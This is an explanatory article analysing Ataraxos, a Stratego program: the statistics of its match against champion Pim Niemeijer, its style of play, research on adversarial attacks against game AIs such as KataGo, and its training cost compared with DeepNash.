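Sokota and colleagues call this margin unprecedented at the highest level. They cite Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, who says that margins between top players are very small because everyone has to take risks. For example, if an unknown piece has an 80 percent chance of being weaker than a Captain, attacking it with the Captain may well be right, but one such attack in five will go wrong. Both players take many gambles like this, so the weaker one wins fairly often. Roelofs knows top-level play well, though past results between leading players would be stronger evidence than his judgment.

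DeepNash won 84 percent of its games on Gravon, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) reported in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*. That figure isn't directly comparable with Ataraxos's 85 percent, because it counts only wins. By that measure, Ataraxos scored 75 percent against Niemeijer. The table uses the same measure for all the main tests of both programs.

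| Program | Opponents | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Players on Gravon, 2022 | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| DeepNash | Players at the 2023 world championship | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, July 2025 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Ataraxos | People at the 2025 world championship | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Ataraxos | Each of five older programs | 100 | 97–99 | 97–99% |

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the opponents were. Niemeijer was among the players who beat DeepNash in 2023, but he lost to Ataraxos by a wide margin.

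### Could it have been luck?

Suppose that Ataraxos and Niemeijer were equally strong. Leaving out the four draws, each of the other 16 games would be like a coin toss, and there would be 2^16, or 65,536, equally likely sequences of results. Ataraxos wins every game in one of these sequences. It wins exactly 15 in another 16 sequences, since its one loss could come in any of the games. The probability of at least 15 wins is therefore

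17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026,

or about 1 in 3,900.

This makes it very unlikely that the two were equal, but it does not show how far apart they were. If Ataraxos won three quarters of its games against Niemeijer in the long run, not counting draws, it would have about a 6 percent chance of winning at least 15 out of 16. Its lead could therefore be smaller than the score suggests, with luck over the three weeks accounting for the difference. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effective win rate runs from 72 to 98 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 160 to nearly 700 Elo points.

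These calculations also treat the games as independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the chances in the next. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that this was far from true. Niemeijer was allowed and expected to change his approach after every game. If he had tried the same bad plan four times, the four losses would be little more informative than one. If he had found a weakness halfway through, his early results would be a poor guide to his chances in the later games.

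The first preprint included another measure, based on two imaginary bettors, one who backed Ataraxos and one who bet evenly on the two sides. By the end of the series, the bettor who backed Ataraxos had more than 2,000 times as much money as the other.

A simpler version of the bet shows why this counts as evidence. Before the series, a bettor decides to put three quarters of her money on Ataraxos and one quarter on Niemeijer in every game. The odds are even, and she gets her money back after a draw. Each win for Ataraxos multiplies her money by 1.5, and each loss halves it. She ends the series with

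1.5^15 × 0.5 ≈ 219

times what she started with. If Ataraxos was never more likely to win than to lose, she could not expect to make a profit, and her chance of ever multiplying her money by 219 was at most 1 in 219. By the same reasoning, the chance of a 2,000-fold gain is at most 1 in 2,000.

This argument still works if Niemeijer learns from one game to the next. It requires only that, before each game, Ataraxos is no more likely to win than to lose, given everything that has happened so far. But it gives much weaker evidence from the same 16 results, 1 in 219 instead of 1 in 3,900.

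Neither approach can explain why Ataraxos was the favorite. If Niemeijer spent several games on risky experiments to learn about the program, that may have made Ataraxos the favorite in those games. A player who experiments this way accepts some early losses in the hope of winning more later, but Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to experiment and use what he learned.

### Other opponents

Ataraxos won 38 of its 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship and lost the other 2. Sokota and colleagues say this confirmed its dominance against a wide range of players and styles.

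The demonstration is useful because a program that had learned to beat only one kind of opponent would probably have lost more often to such a varied group. If the 40 games were a fair sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate would be 83 to 99 percent. But the attendees chose whether to play, and they had less reason to concentrate in a casual game than in a paid match or a tournament. They also had much less chance to study the program than Niemeijer did. He drew a fifth of his games and they drew none, which suggests that most of them were easier to beat than he was.

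DeepNash won a smaller share of its games in its own demonstration two years earlier. If both programs had been equally likely to win each game, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of finishing at least this far ahead. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the opponents may have differed in strength. DeepNash faced several of the highest-ranked players, and a few more games against them would have lowered its score even if it had played just as well.

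The matches against older programs are weaker evidence of Ataraxos's strength against people, because DeepNash did about as well in such matches and still lost to Niemeijer. The small differences between the five scores could easily be due to chance.

Ataraxos learned only from games against itself, where it would rarely see the kinds of moves that hand-written programs make. A program that had learned to handle only sensible opponents might have misread these moves and lost to much weaker players, but Ataraxos did not have this problem with any of the five programs.

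### How far can one match be trusted?

The evidence is obviously limited because only one elite player took part in the formal match. Zewe wrote that Ataraxos had defeated "top-ranked human players" by a large margin, but for the full game this claim rests mainly on Niemeijer. Other players have won world titles too, including Sem van Geffen, who won his first in August 2026, according to Omroep Brabant's *Sem (22) is wereldkampioen Stratego* (2026). A player with a different style might do better against Ataraxos than Niemeijer did.

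That is possible but unlikely to change the overall conclusion. If the top players are as close in strength as Roelofs says, the others should be roughly as strong as Niemeijer. One of them could break even with Ataraxos only by exploiting a weakness that Niemeijer could not. The championship games and the wins over three of the four leading players of Barrage Stratego are some evidence against an obvious weakness of this kind. A few more 20-game series against other champions would be better evidence.

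Another objection is that Niemeijer had to play online and fairly quickly. The 20 games averaged 612 moves, about 306 of them his. With 15 minutes in reserve and 3 free seconds per move, he had an average of just under 6 seconds for each. The longest game lasted 1,420 moves, which left him little more than 4 seconds per move. In that time, he had to choose a move while remembering how enemy pieces had behaved, perhaps hundreds of moves earlier. Ataraxos keeps a complete record of the game and doesn't get tired.

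A slower game might therefore help a person more than Ataraxos, whose search can improve its play only up to a point. But these were the default time limits on Strategus, and Niemeijer's two online world titles suggest that he was comfortable playing on a website. Ataraxos also used less than half of its free time on an average move. The match shows that Ataraxos is stronger at the pace of ordinary online play, but not how much of its lead would remain if Niemeijer had several minutes for each important decision.

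The team that built Ataraxos also organized the match. It chose the opponent, the number of games and the payments, and it had an interest in a convincing win. The opinions of Franka, Roelofs and the former world champion Vincent de Boer come from the team's own paper, where the team naturally quoted remarks that help its case.

Several facts make the result harder to dismiss on these grounds. The games took place on an independent website with its usual rules, and AtaraxosAI lets anyone replay all 20, so strong players can judge whether Niemeijer played below his usual level. He stood to earn money from every win and draw, and he was defending a reputation as the best in the world. De Boer helped develop DeepNash, so he had no obvious reason to flatter a rival program.

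De Boer considered the rule that only the human could adapt a large handicap for Ataraxos. It is harder to judge how much the rule mattered in practice. To benefit from it, Niemeijer needed to notice a weakness among the program's random choices, test his idea in later games, and then use it often enough to affect the score. He may not have had time to do this in 20 games. The rule still favored him, since Ataraxos had never trained on human games and could learn nothing about him during the series.

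### What "superhuman" means here

The first preprint describes Ataraxos as "vastly superhuman". A program is superhuman, in the ordinary sense, if it plays better than the best people under normal conditions. The Niemeijer series is good evidence that Ataraxos does, at least at online speeds. Even an effective win rate of 72 percent, the lower end of the rough interval, would be a large lead if Roelofs is right about how close top players usually are. The case for "vastly" is weaker because 20 games are too few to measure the size of the lead precisely, and Elo is an unreliable measure of such gaps in Stratego.

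Ataraxos can be superhuman without playing perfectly. It can score 85 percent against Niemeijer because he makes mistakes, even if it also makes mistakes that he did not find.

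## How does its play differ from human play?

Ataraxos learned without any human games, so its training did not favor human ways of playing. Sokota and colleagues measured a few of its habits and also reported what players said about it. The players' remarks are weaker evidence, because the researchers don't say how many people made them and someone who has just lost to a program may find its moves stranger or cleverer than they were. For how humans play, the researchers refer readers to Vincent de Boer's 2007 thesis on his program Invincible.

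### Setups

In about two thirds of Ataraxos's setups, every square next to the Flag holds a Bomb. Only about 1 in 570 random setups would have this arrangement, so the program learned on its own a defense that human players also use. Only a Miner can break through the Bombs. But they cannot stop attackers elsewhere, and a cluster of pieces that never move gives the opponent an obvious place to look for the Flag.

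Leaving the Flag exposed in the other third of setups makes the enclosed ones safer. If Bombs always enclosed the Flag, an opponent could rule out any unmoved piece as the Flag once one of its neighbors had moved. Red mixes for the same reason in the toy game with two corners, where it does best by choosing the weaker hiding place a third of the time, though the matching fraction is a coincidence. Some of the variety may also be left over from the training bonus for unusual setups, although that bonus was tiny by the end.

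Players said that Ataraxos puts its Flag in a back corner more often than people do. People consider corner Flags difficult to defend, and the layout of the board suggests one reason. If a Miner captures a Bomb next to a corner Flag, the defender can attack that Miner from only two squares. If the Flag is in the middle of the back row, the defender can attack a Miner that captures the Bomb in front of it from three. But a corner Flag needs only two Bombs to enclose it instead of three, which leaves four to place elsewhere.

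Ataraxos places Bombs in the two rows nearest the enemy more often than people do, according to the players. These Bombs get in the way of its own pieces and usually don't protect the Flag, but they make it risky to attack any unmoved piece near the front. If an opponent never put Bombs there, the main risk in attacking those pieces with a General would be hitting the Marshal.

The players called Ataraxos's setups aggressive because it often places valuable pieces at or near the front. Enemy Scouts can identify those pieces early, but the pieces can attack without waiting for others to move out of the way. This also gives away less information, since moving a piece reveals that it is neither a Bomb nor the Flag.

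Players found that Ataraxos's setups had a less predictable structure than human ones. If a player always puts the Spy directly behind the General, an opponent who identifies the General has also found the Spy. Ataraxos also flips its setups from left to right at random after the setup network produces them, so it cannot favor one side of the board. The flip doesn't weaken a setup because the left and right halves of the board are mirror images.

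Sokota and colleagues estimated how often Ataraxos places each type of piece on each square, and they show all 20 setups from the series against Niemeijer. They did not compare these figures with a similar count of human setups, so the comparisons with people still depend on the players' judgment.

### Pieces that are hard to read

Players also said that Ataraxos's moves reveal less about the ranks of its pieces than human moves do. The backwards thinking de Boer described to Delta relies on such clues and works best when the opponent treats strong and weak pieces differently.

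Suppose a hidden red piece stands next to a revealed blue Captain, and Blue thinks it equally likely to be a Major or a Sergeant. If Red would withdraw a Sergeant 90 percent of the time and a Major 10 percent of the time, Blue can be 90 percent sure that a piece that withdraws is a Sergeant. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, Blue can be only 60 percent sure. But to hide the piece's identity this way, Red must sometimes leave a Sergeant in danger and sometimes pass up capturing a Captain with a Major.

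Self-play encourages this kind of concealment. The opponent is a copy of the same network and can learn to exploit habits that give away a piece's rank, so those habits tend to lose games and become less common with training. The move network's input also includes a rough estimate of what the opponent could infer about Ataraxos's own pieces. The estimate gives the probability of every type for each piece, assuming that the setup and all moves so far were random.

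DeepNash learned under similar pressure, and DeepMind described its style of play as converging to an equilibrium. One would expect any program that gets close to an equilibrium to play unpredictably.

### Bluffs and gambles

Players reported that Ataraxos uses certain bluffs less often than people do, but also plays others that people consider too risky to try. One of the researchers told Zewe that bluffing often makes each bluff less valuable because opponents come to expect it. The best bluffing rate also depends on how much a player loses when a bluff fails.

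In the small bluffing game from earlier, Red advances a weak piece with probability b. Suppose that Blue now wins c instead of 2 by standing against a weak piece. Its average loss from standing is then

(2 − c × b) / (1 + b).

Red should bluff just often enough to make this equal to 1, the cost of fleeing, which happens when b = 1/(1 + c).

| Cost of a failed bluff (c) | How often Red should bluff with a weak piece | Red's average score |
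|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.55 |

Red averages 0.50 without bluffing, so even a bluff that loses 9 when it fails is worth playing one time in ten. A person who has seen such a bluff fail badly may stop using it, and people struggle to do something one time in ten without falling into a pattern. Ataraxos chooses its moves at random from calculated probabilities, so it can keep using a risky bluff at a low rate. This explanation fits what the players described, but it doesn't prove that Ataraxos bluffs at the right rates in Stratego.

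Some players thought its gambles were arrogant because they showed too little respect for the opponent. A person might avoid a certain attack against a champion but try it against a beginner. Ataraxos doesn't adjust for the opponent's skill, because its search treats every opponent as a copy of its own network.

### Keeping Scouts

Ataraxos is also more likely than people to keep its Scouts until late in the game. Players are often tempted to use them early to identify enemy pieces, and Invincible also assigned a value to this information.

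A player who saves Scouts knows less about the opponent's pieces in the opening and middle of the game. According to the players, Ataraxos is better than people at playing with less information than the opponent, so waiting may hurt it less. Scouts also become more useful as battles clear the board, because they can travel further. Suppose Blue has only three unmoved pieces left, the Flag and two Bombs, and Red cannot tell them apart. If a red Scout has a clear path to one of them, attacking it has a one in three chance of winning the game immediately. If the Scout hits a Bomb, Red loses a weak piece and knows the Flag is one of the other two.

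### Game 11 and early draws

In game 11 against Niemeijer, Ataraxos accepted a draw in the opening. Sokota and colleagues say it is more willing than people to do this when pressing forward would have a negative expected value.

A draw scores 0, so it is better than any plan with a negative average score. If Red's most promising attack averages −0.05, equivalent to a win rate of 47.5 percent, Red does better by moving a piece back and forth, as long as Blue cannot take advantage of the delay. A human player might attack anyway, because the odds seem close to even or because such an early draw feels like a waste of a game.

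Both players can be in this situation at once. The side that advances shows which of its pieces can move, and it may have to attack unknown pieces. If each side would rather wait for the other, neither has a good reason to start. Niemeijer's payments gave him similar incentives, since the bonus for a draw was half the bonus for a win.

A player who wants a draw under the 200-move rule has to avoid battle for 100 turns in a row. Ataraxos chooses its moves at random, so it has to favor quiet moves very consistently. With even a 1 percent chance of attacking on each turn, it would get through all 100 without a battle only 37 percent of the time. The network can account for the rule because its input includes the fraction of the limit already used. After 100 quiet moves against Niemeijer, this fraction was one half, the same as after 50 quiet moves in training, where the limit was 100.

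Ataraxos does not play for draws regardless of the position. It won game 3 against Niemeijer in 213 moves, about a third of the series average, and it drew none of its 40 games at the world championship.

### Delay when behind

Players said Ataraxos fights harder than people when it is losing. It stalls and keeps harassing enemy pieces to slow the opponent's progress, which some of the players consider rude. The rules against repetition limit these tactics but do not prevent them.

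Stalling also follows from the scoring. If Ataraxos has a 90 percent chance of losing and a 10 percent chance of drawing, and stalling raises the chance of a draw to 30 percent, its expected score rises from −0.9 to −0.7. Training did not factor in manners or game length, so it gave the program no incentive to avoid stalling.

The shorter limit in training may have affected this habit in two ways. When a draw is only 100 quiet moves away, a player who is ahead has to make progress sooner, but a player who is behind has more to gain from stalling. Against Niemeijer, Ataraxos had to hold out twice as long for a draw as it did in training.

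The players also praised its defense, long-term planning, handling of the transition to the endgame, and ability to punish mistakes. These are signs of strength more than of a particular style, and any player who had just won by a wide margin would probably receive similar praise.

### What self-play games look like

The games Ataraxos played against itself in training lasted much longer than games between people, and a much higher proportion ended in draws. On average, the training games were about twice as long as its games against Niemeijer.

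The training rules probably don't explain the difference in length, because their 100-move limit ended quiet games sooner than the 200-move limit on Strategus would have. The difference in draws is harder to interpret. Some drawn games would have continued under the longer limit, and one side might then have won. Two copies of the same network are also equally strong and good at defending poor positions, while people make more mistakes that let an opponent finish the game.

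Sokota and colleagues also found that the players who moved first and second did about equally well, which supports the common belief among Stratego players that it doesn't matter who starts. A small advantage could still exist, since frequent draws bring both sides' average scores closer to zero, but a large one should have shown up over so many games.

### The feeling that it is lucky

Players said Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky. It always appeared to have the right pieces in the right places, its gambles paid off, and its opponents made the moves it needed.

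Good judgment can look like luck, because opponents see only the results of a player's attacks. Suppose two players each attack 20 unknown pieces. If one chooses targets she has an 80 percent chance of beating and the other chooses targets with a 65 percent chance, the first wins 16 battles on average and the second wins 13.

The team could test the players' claim that Ataraxos was lucky by comparing the belief network's estimates before each attack with what the attack revealed. If Ataraxos won many more battles than the estimates predicted, the players were right. If it won about as many as predicted, its success came from choosing good attacks.

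## Could an opponent learn to exploit it?

Ataraxos could be stronger than every human player and still lose most of its games to an opponent that had learned to exploit its mistakes. Its results against people are good evidence of its strength, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against such an opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, an exploitable policy can score better against some opponents than a policy nobody can exploit. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player loses 1/4 of a point per game on average. No other reply does better, so the policy's exploitability is 1/4. But the same policy gains 1/4 of a point per game on average against anyone who always plays scissors, while an even mix, which nobody can exploit, would only break even.

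Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. The reverse doesn't follow.

### Searching for the worst case

To calculate a policy's exploitability, researchers freeze the policy and find the other player's best strategy against it. Working backwards from the end of the game, they take each situation that player could face, calculate how likely each hidden state is under the frozen policy, and pick the action with the best average result. *StratFormer* (2026) computes a policy with an exploitability below 0.000001 for a small poker game with 936 such situations. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that choosing every action at random has an exploitability of 2.37 in Leduc poker, a game of about that size.

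The calculation has to cover the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues called it barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Stratego's game tree has about 10^535 states.

In large games, researchers instead build an opponent to attack the policy and measure how much that opponent wins. If the attacker wins 0.3 points per game more than a perfect player would allow, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed.

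Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a simple attacker of this kind. It has access to the policy it is attacking, so after each action it can update the probability of every hand the other program might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. The top three programs in a 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling could test two of these programs, and both lost several big blinds per hand to the attacker, compared with the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand.

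Timbers's team used a more general method, training a new program to beat a frozen one through reinforcement learning and search. In Leduc poker, the method found 86 percent of the exploitability of a random player. In chess, it beat an early version of a program the team had trained, but not later versions. The researchers suspected that their attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

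A strong opponent can miss a weakness if it isn't looking for one. In Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable policy won only 30 percent as much against a much weaker program as a specialized attacker could have.

This method would need changes for Stratego, because it requires the probability of every possible hidden state. An attacker could sample from a belief network instead. Ataraxos's own belief network would work well, because it learned to identify pieces from how Ataraxos arranges and moves them.

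### What Niemeijer could find

The best evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit is that Pim Niemeijer had an effective win rate of 15 percent, even though he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a policy he knew would not change. He had a similar opportunity in Barrage Stratego, where he played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and then 50 against it with search. Both versions used the same setup policy, so he already knew something about that policy when the second series began. His effective win rate still fell from 45 to 33 percent, though search had also made Ataraxos stronger.

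But one person can test only a few ideas in 20 games. Suppose Niemeijer had a 10 percent chance of winning each game and found a tactic that tripled it. If he tried the tactic five times, he would still have a 17 percent chance of winning none of those games, in which case he might reasonably give it up. Perolat and colleagues said DeepNash's wide range of setups made it hard for a human to find patterns to exploit, and the same is probably true of Ataraxos. A program that could play millions of games against Ataraxos might find patterns a person would miss.

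Sokota and colleagues do not report testing Ataraxos against a program trained specifically to beat it, or estimating how exploitable it is. The final run avoided the collapse in entropy that often left other networks easy to exploit, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that Ataraxos would be hard to exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

The best-known attack of this kind is on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but not its parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

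The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so the team began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. They then gradually increased KataGo's search, measured in visits, which are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

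They repeated the training against this patched version and got a second adversary that uses a different strategy. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the patch.

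| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

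The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Three weeks of testing by one Stratego champion is therefore limited evidence that opponents can't learn to exploit Ataraxos.

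### Attempts at defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against new versions that used even modest search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against one of those versions at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same attack.

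In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives their results, along with one at 65,536 visits from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

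| Defense | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% |
| Same version, different adversary | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Same version and adversary as the row above | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 visits | 81% |
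| Same version, different adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeated positions to keep it from recapturing. The defenses still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

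Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but each defense failed against close variations, even ones that a human player would handle the same way.

More recent papers add ways to look for weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations where a fixed policy blunders and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) studies a problem like Niemeijer's, in which a player faces the same opponent repeatedly and may change strategy between hands. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program to exploit weak play and compares its winnings with the most that any player could win from the same opponent. The paper calculates that maximum for miniature poker games, but nobody could calculate it for Ataraxos.

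### Would a similar attack work in Stratego?

Ataraxos may be harder to attack than KataGo. In Go, an adversary can see the whole board while steering the game towards a position that KataGo misjudges. A Stratego adversary would have to do this without knowing what most of Ataraxos's pieces are, and Ataraxos also randomizes its setups and moves.

Ataraxos was also trained differently from KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from self-play against an identical opponent, which may discourage exploration. They suggest that training with methods like DeepNash's might reveal such attacks and remove the weakness. Ataraxos trains against itself too, but its training encourages randomness, which serves much the same purpose as DeepNash's penalties and should expose it to a wider range of play. Nobody has reported testing whether this is enough to prevent such attacks.

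Randomizing protects a player only if the probabilities are roughly right. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses randomly but favors rock will lose on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested also randomized in a game of hidden information but were still highly exploitable. However, much of their weakness came from treating groups of similar hands as identical to save computation, a shortcut that Ataraxos doesn't use.

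Ataraxos also randomizes very little between moves that it rates very differently. Suppose the move network gives two moves equal probabilities, but one is a terrible mistake that the search wrongly rates 0.5 higher than the other on the scale from −1 to 1. By the search formula, Ataraxos would then be about 7 billion times more likely to play the mistake than the better move. KataGo made larger rating errors than this in the ring attack, where it estimated that it was almost certain to win games it was about to lose.

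Search might not catch such an error, because its rollouts and forecasts come from the same move network. Ataraxos's rating collapsed when search ran without being pulled towards that network's choices, which suggests that the network has peculiarities an opponent could find.

Ataraxos probably has exploitable weaknesses, as almost any policy for a game this large does, but it is much less clear that any is as serious as KataGo's. In Go, capturing one huge group can settle the game. A Stratego adversary would still have to take risks against hidden pieces, so even a successful attack might win 60 or 70 percent of games, rather than the 97 percent achieved against KataGo.

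Sokota and colleagues state in their paper that the code for the Stratego experiments is now public, so other researchers can try to train an opponent that exploits Ataraxos. The full program takes 1.26 seconds per move, so it would need about 12 years on one H100 to play its side of a million games as long as those against Niemeijer. An attacker would therefore probably start with the much faster move network and add search later, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. If the attack took the same share of the original training computation as theirs did, it would cost about $1,100 at most. As of early December 2026, no independent attack on Ataraxos or replication of its results appears to have been published.

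## What did it cost, and why so little?

The team trained Ataraxos's setup and move networks on 16 H100s for seven days, then its belief network on 4 H100s for four days. In processor-hours, that is

16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 2,688 + 384 = 3,072.

Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than $8,000, using the 2025 prices of Voltage Park, a company that rents out H100 processors. That works out to at most about $2.60 per processor per hour.

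DeepNash trained on 1,024 nodes of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. The table sets the two training runs side by side.

| | Ataraxos | DeepNash | DeepNash's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours | 3,072 | 1.5–2.2 million | 480–720 |
| Cost at 2025 prices | Under $8,000 | $3–4.5 million | At least 375–560 |
| Games | 163 million | 5.5 billion | 34 |
| Training examples | About 50 billion | 5–10 trillion | 100–200 |

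### What the two bills leave out

The estimate for DeepNash is rough. Perolat and colleagues reported the number of nodes but not how long training took. One of DeepNash's authors told the Ataraxos team from memory that it took two to three months and used TPU v3s, the third generation of Google's AI chip. The estimate also implies a rent of about $2 per node per hour, and a node with several chips would have cost more. But these are prices for outside customers, and DeepMind probably paid less because Google owns it. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, DeepNash's training run would still have cost at least 37 times as much as Ataraxos's.

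The $8,000 covers only the final run, not salaries, hardware purchases, or any of the earlier experiments, including the attempts to use search during self-play. New York University's computing team provided the processors. Sokota and colleagues tuned their settings partly on shorter runs, which kept the experiments cheaper, but they don't report how much computing the whole project used. If it used 50 times as much as the final run, the total would be about $400,000.

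The estimate for DeepNash leaves out the same things, so the comparison between final runs is fair. The gap between the projects' full costs was probably much smaller, because paying the researchers cost far more than $8,000. The DeepNash paper has 34 authors and the Ataraxos paper has six.

Ataraxos also needs computing power to play, since it searches before every move. At 1.26 seconds per move, an average game against Niemeijer used about 28 cents' worth of H100 time, not counting the wait for his moves. DeepNash did far less computation per move. Even so, Ataraxos would have to play more than ten million such games before its search cost as much as DeepNash's training.

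### Fewer games, and cheaper ones

DeepNash made 7.21 million updates to its network and used 768 games for each, which gives the 5.5 billion games in the table. A faster processor would have played those games sooner without changing how much the program learned from each one. Ataraxos played better against people after training on 34 times fewer games, so faster machines cannot be the only reason it cost so little.

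The first stage of Ataraxos's training, which produced the setup and move networks, cost about $7,000, or 23,000 games per dollar. DeepNash's training got between 1,200 and 1,800 games per dollar. It used 34 times as many games, and each game cost 13 to 19 times as much, so the total was 430 to 640 times the cost of Ataraxos's first stage.

Newer hardware probably explains a good part of the difference in price per game. The H100 came out several years after the TPU v3 and is much faster, but by these estimates it cost only slightly more per hour to rent in 2025.

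The gap in training examples is even wider than the gap in games, but it is harder to interpret. Ataraxos played 208 billion moves and trained its move network on about a quarter of them, after filtering out those with small advantages. DeepNash trained on complete games. It also chose a piece and a destination as two separate decisions, which may have doubled its count of examples.

Ataraxos may have needed fewer games partly because its network received more information, so the smaller number doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the learning algorithm. Its input includes a detailed record of how each piece has behaved since the start of the game. DeepNash's input listed the last 40 moves and what the rules implied about each piece, but much less about earlier behavior. In games against people, Perolat and colleagues noticed that this was sometimes too little history to judge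 a position, so they added a rule to track a few telling patterns, such as a piece that had passed up a chance to capture the Marshal and so was probably not the Spy.

The totals also show only when each team stopped training. DeepNash might have reached most of its final strength after one billion games, in which case its total of 5.5 billion exaggerates how slowly it learned. A fair test would train both algorithms with the same network, input and hardware, and compare their strength after equal numbers of games. Rudolph and colleagues did something like this in much smaller games, where standard methods usually did better than DeepNash's algorithm. Neither team reports such a test in full Stratego.

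### Keeping the game on the graphics processor

A self-play program repeatedly applies the rules of the game and runs its neural network. Researchers often apply the rules on an ordinary processor and run the network on a graphics processor such as the H100, which requires copying data between the two. DeepNash's training worked roughly this way, with the rules running on ordinary processors and finished games queued in main memory.

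Sokota and colleagues wrote a Stratego simulator that runs entirely on the graphics processor. It can make about 10 million board updates per second on one H100 while enforcing the rules against endless chasing. During training, each H100 ran 1,536 games at once. When a game ended, a new one started immediately. The games soon fell out of step, so each round of training included openings, middlegames and endgames.

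At full speed on 16 H100s, the simulator could have applied the rules for all 208 billion moves in about 22 minutes. Almost all of the week therefore went on other work, mainly running and training the move network. A simulator 100 times slower would have added about a day and a half.

Memory was another constraint. Between one round of training and the next, each H100 produced about 310,000 positions (1,536 games × 202 moves). The input for each position consists of about 480 grids, which hold roughly 48,000 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, storing the inputs for every position would take about 30 of the 80 gigabytes an H100 usually has. Recording only which piece stands on each square would take about a thousandth as much.

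The simulator keeps a compact history of each game and rebuilds the full input when the network needs it. The program calculates the same input twice, once to choose a move and again to learn from it, because a modern graphics processor can redo the calculation much faster than it can fetch the stored result from an ordinary processor's memory. The history occupies a fixed block of memory, where new positions overwrite the oldest ones.

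The search uses the same simulator. The belief network's guesses about the hidden pieces go straight into new boards on the graphics processor, and the rollouts start from there.

Less precise arithmetic also reduced the cost. Programs commonly store each number in 32 bits, but Ataraxos used a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It covers about the same range of numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits, so 1.003 is rounded to 1. Neural networks usually tolerate such rounding because each output depends on many numbers. Bfloat16 made each training iteration about three times faster, and the team saw no loss in playing strength.

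Filtering out moves with small advantages made training another 2.5 times faster. Without either method, the first stage would have taken more than seven weeks and cost about $52,000, assuming the two slowdowns multiply. That is less than 2 percent of the lower estimate of DeepNash's cost, so the two methods account for only a small part of the difference in dollars.

A larger move network learned more from each game but needed more time to play and train, so the team looked for a size that balanced learning against speed. The network has 14.7 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current AI systems.

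The team could not have kept cutting the cost without making the program weaker. In one test, they trained it on a single processor. Its rating rose along a similarly shaped curve but stayed substantially lower throughout. They ran this test only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Did it outperform a more expensive system?

Zewe wrote that Ataraxos played Stratego better than the next best models and cost far less to train. Of the systems that Ataraxos's developers compare it with, only DeepNash could be one of those models, because the older programs followed hand-written rules and had no training costs.

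Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. Sokota and colleagues offered to build any software a match would need, but DeepNash no longer ran. The comparison therefore has to rely on their results against other opponents.

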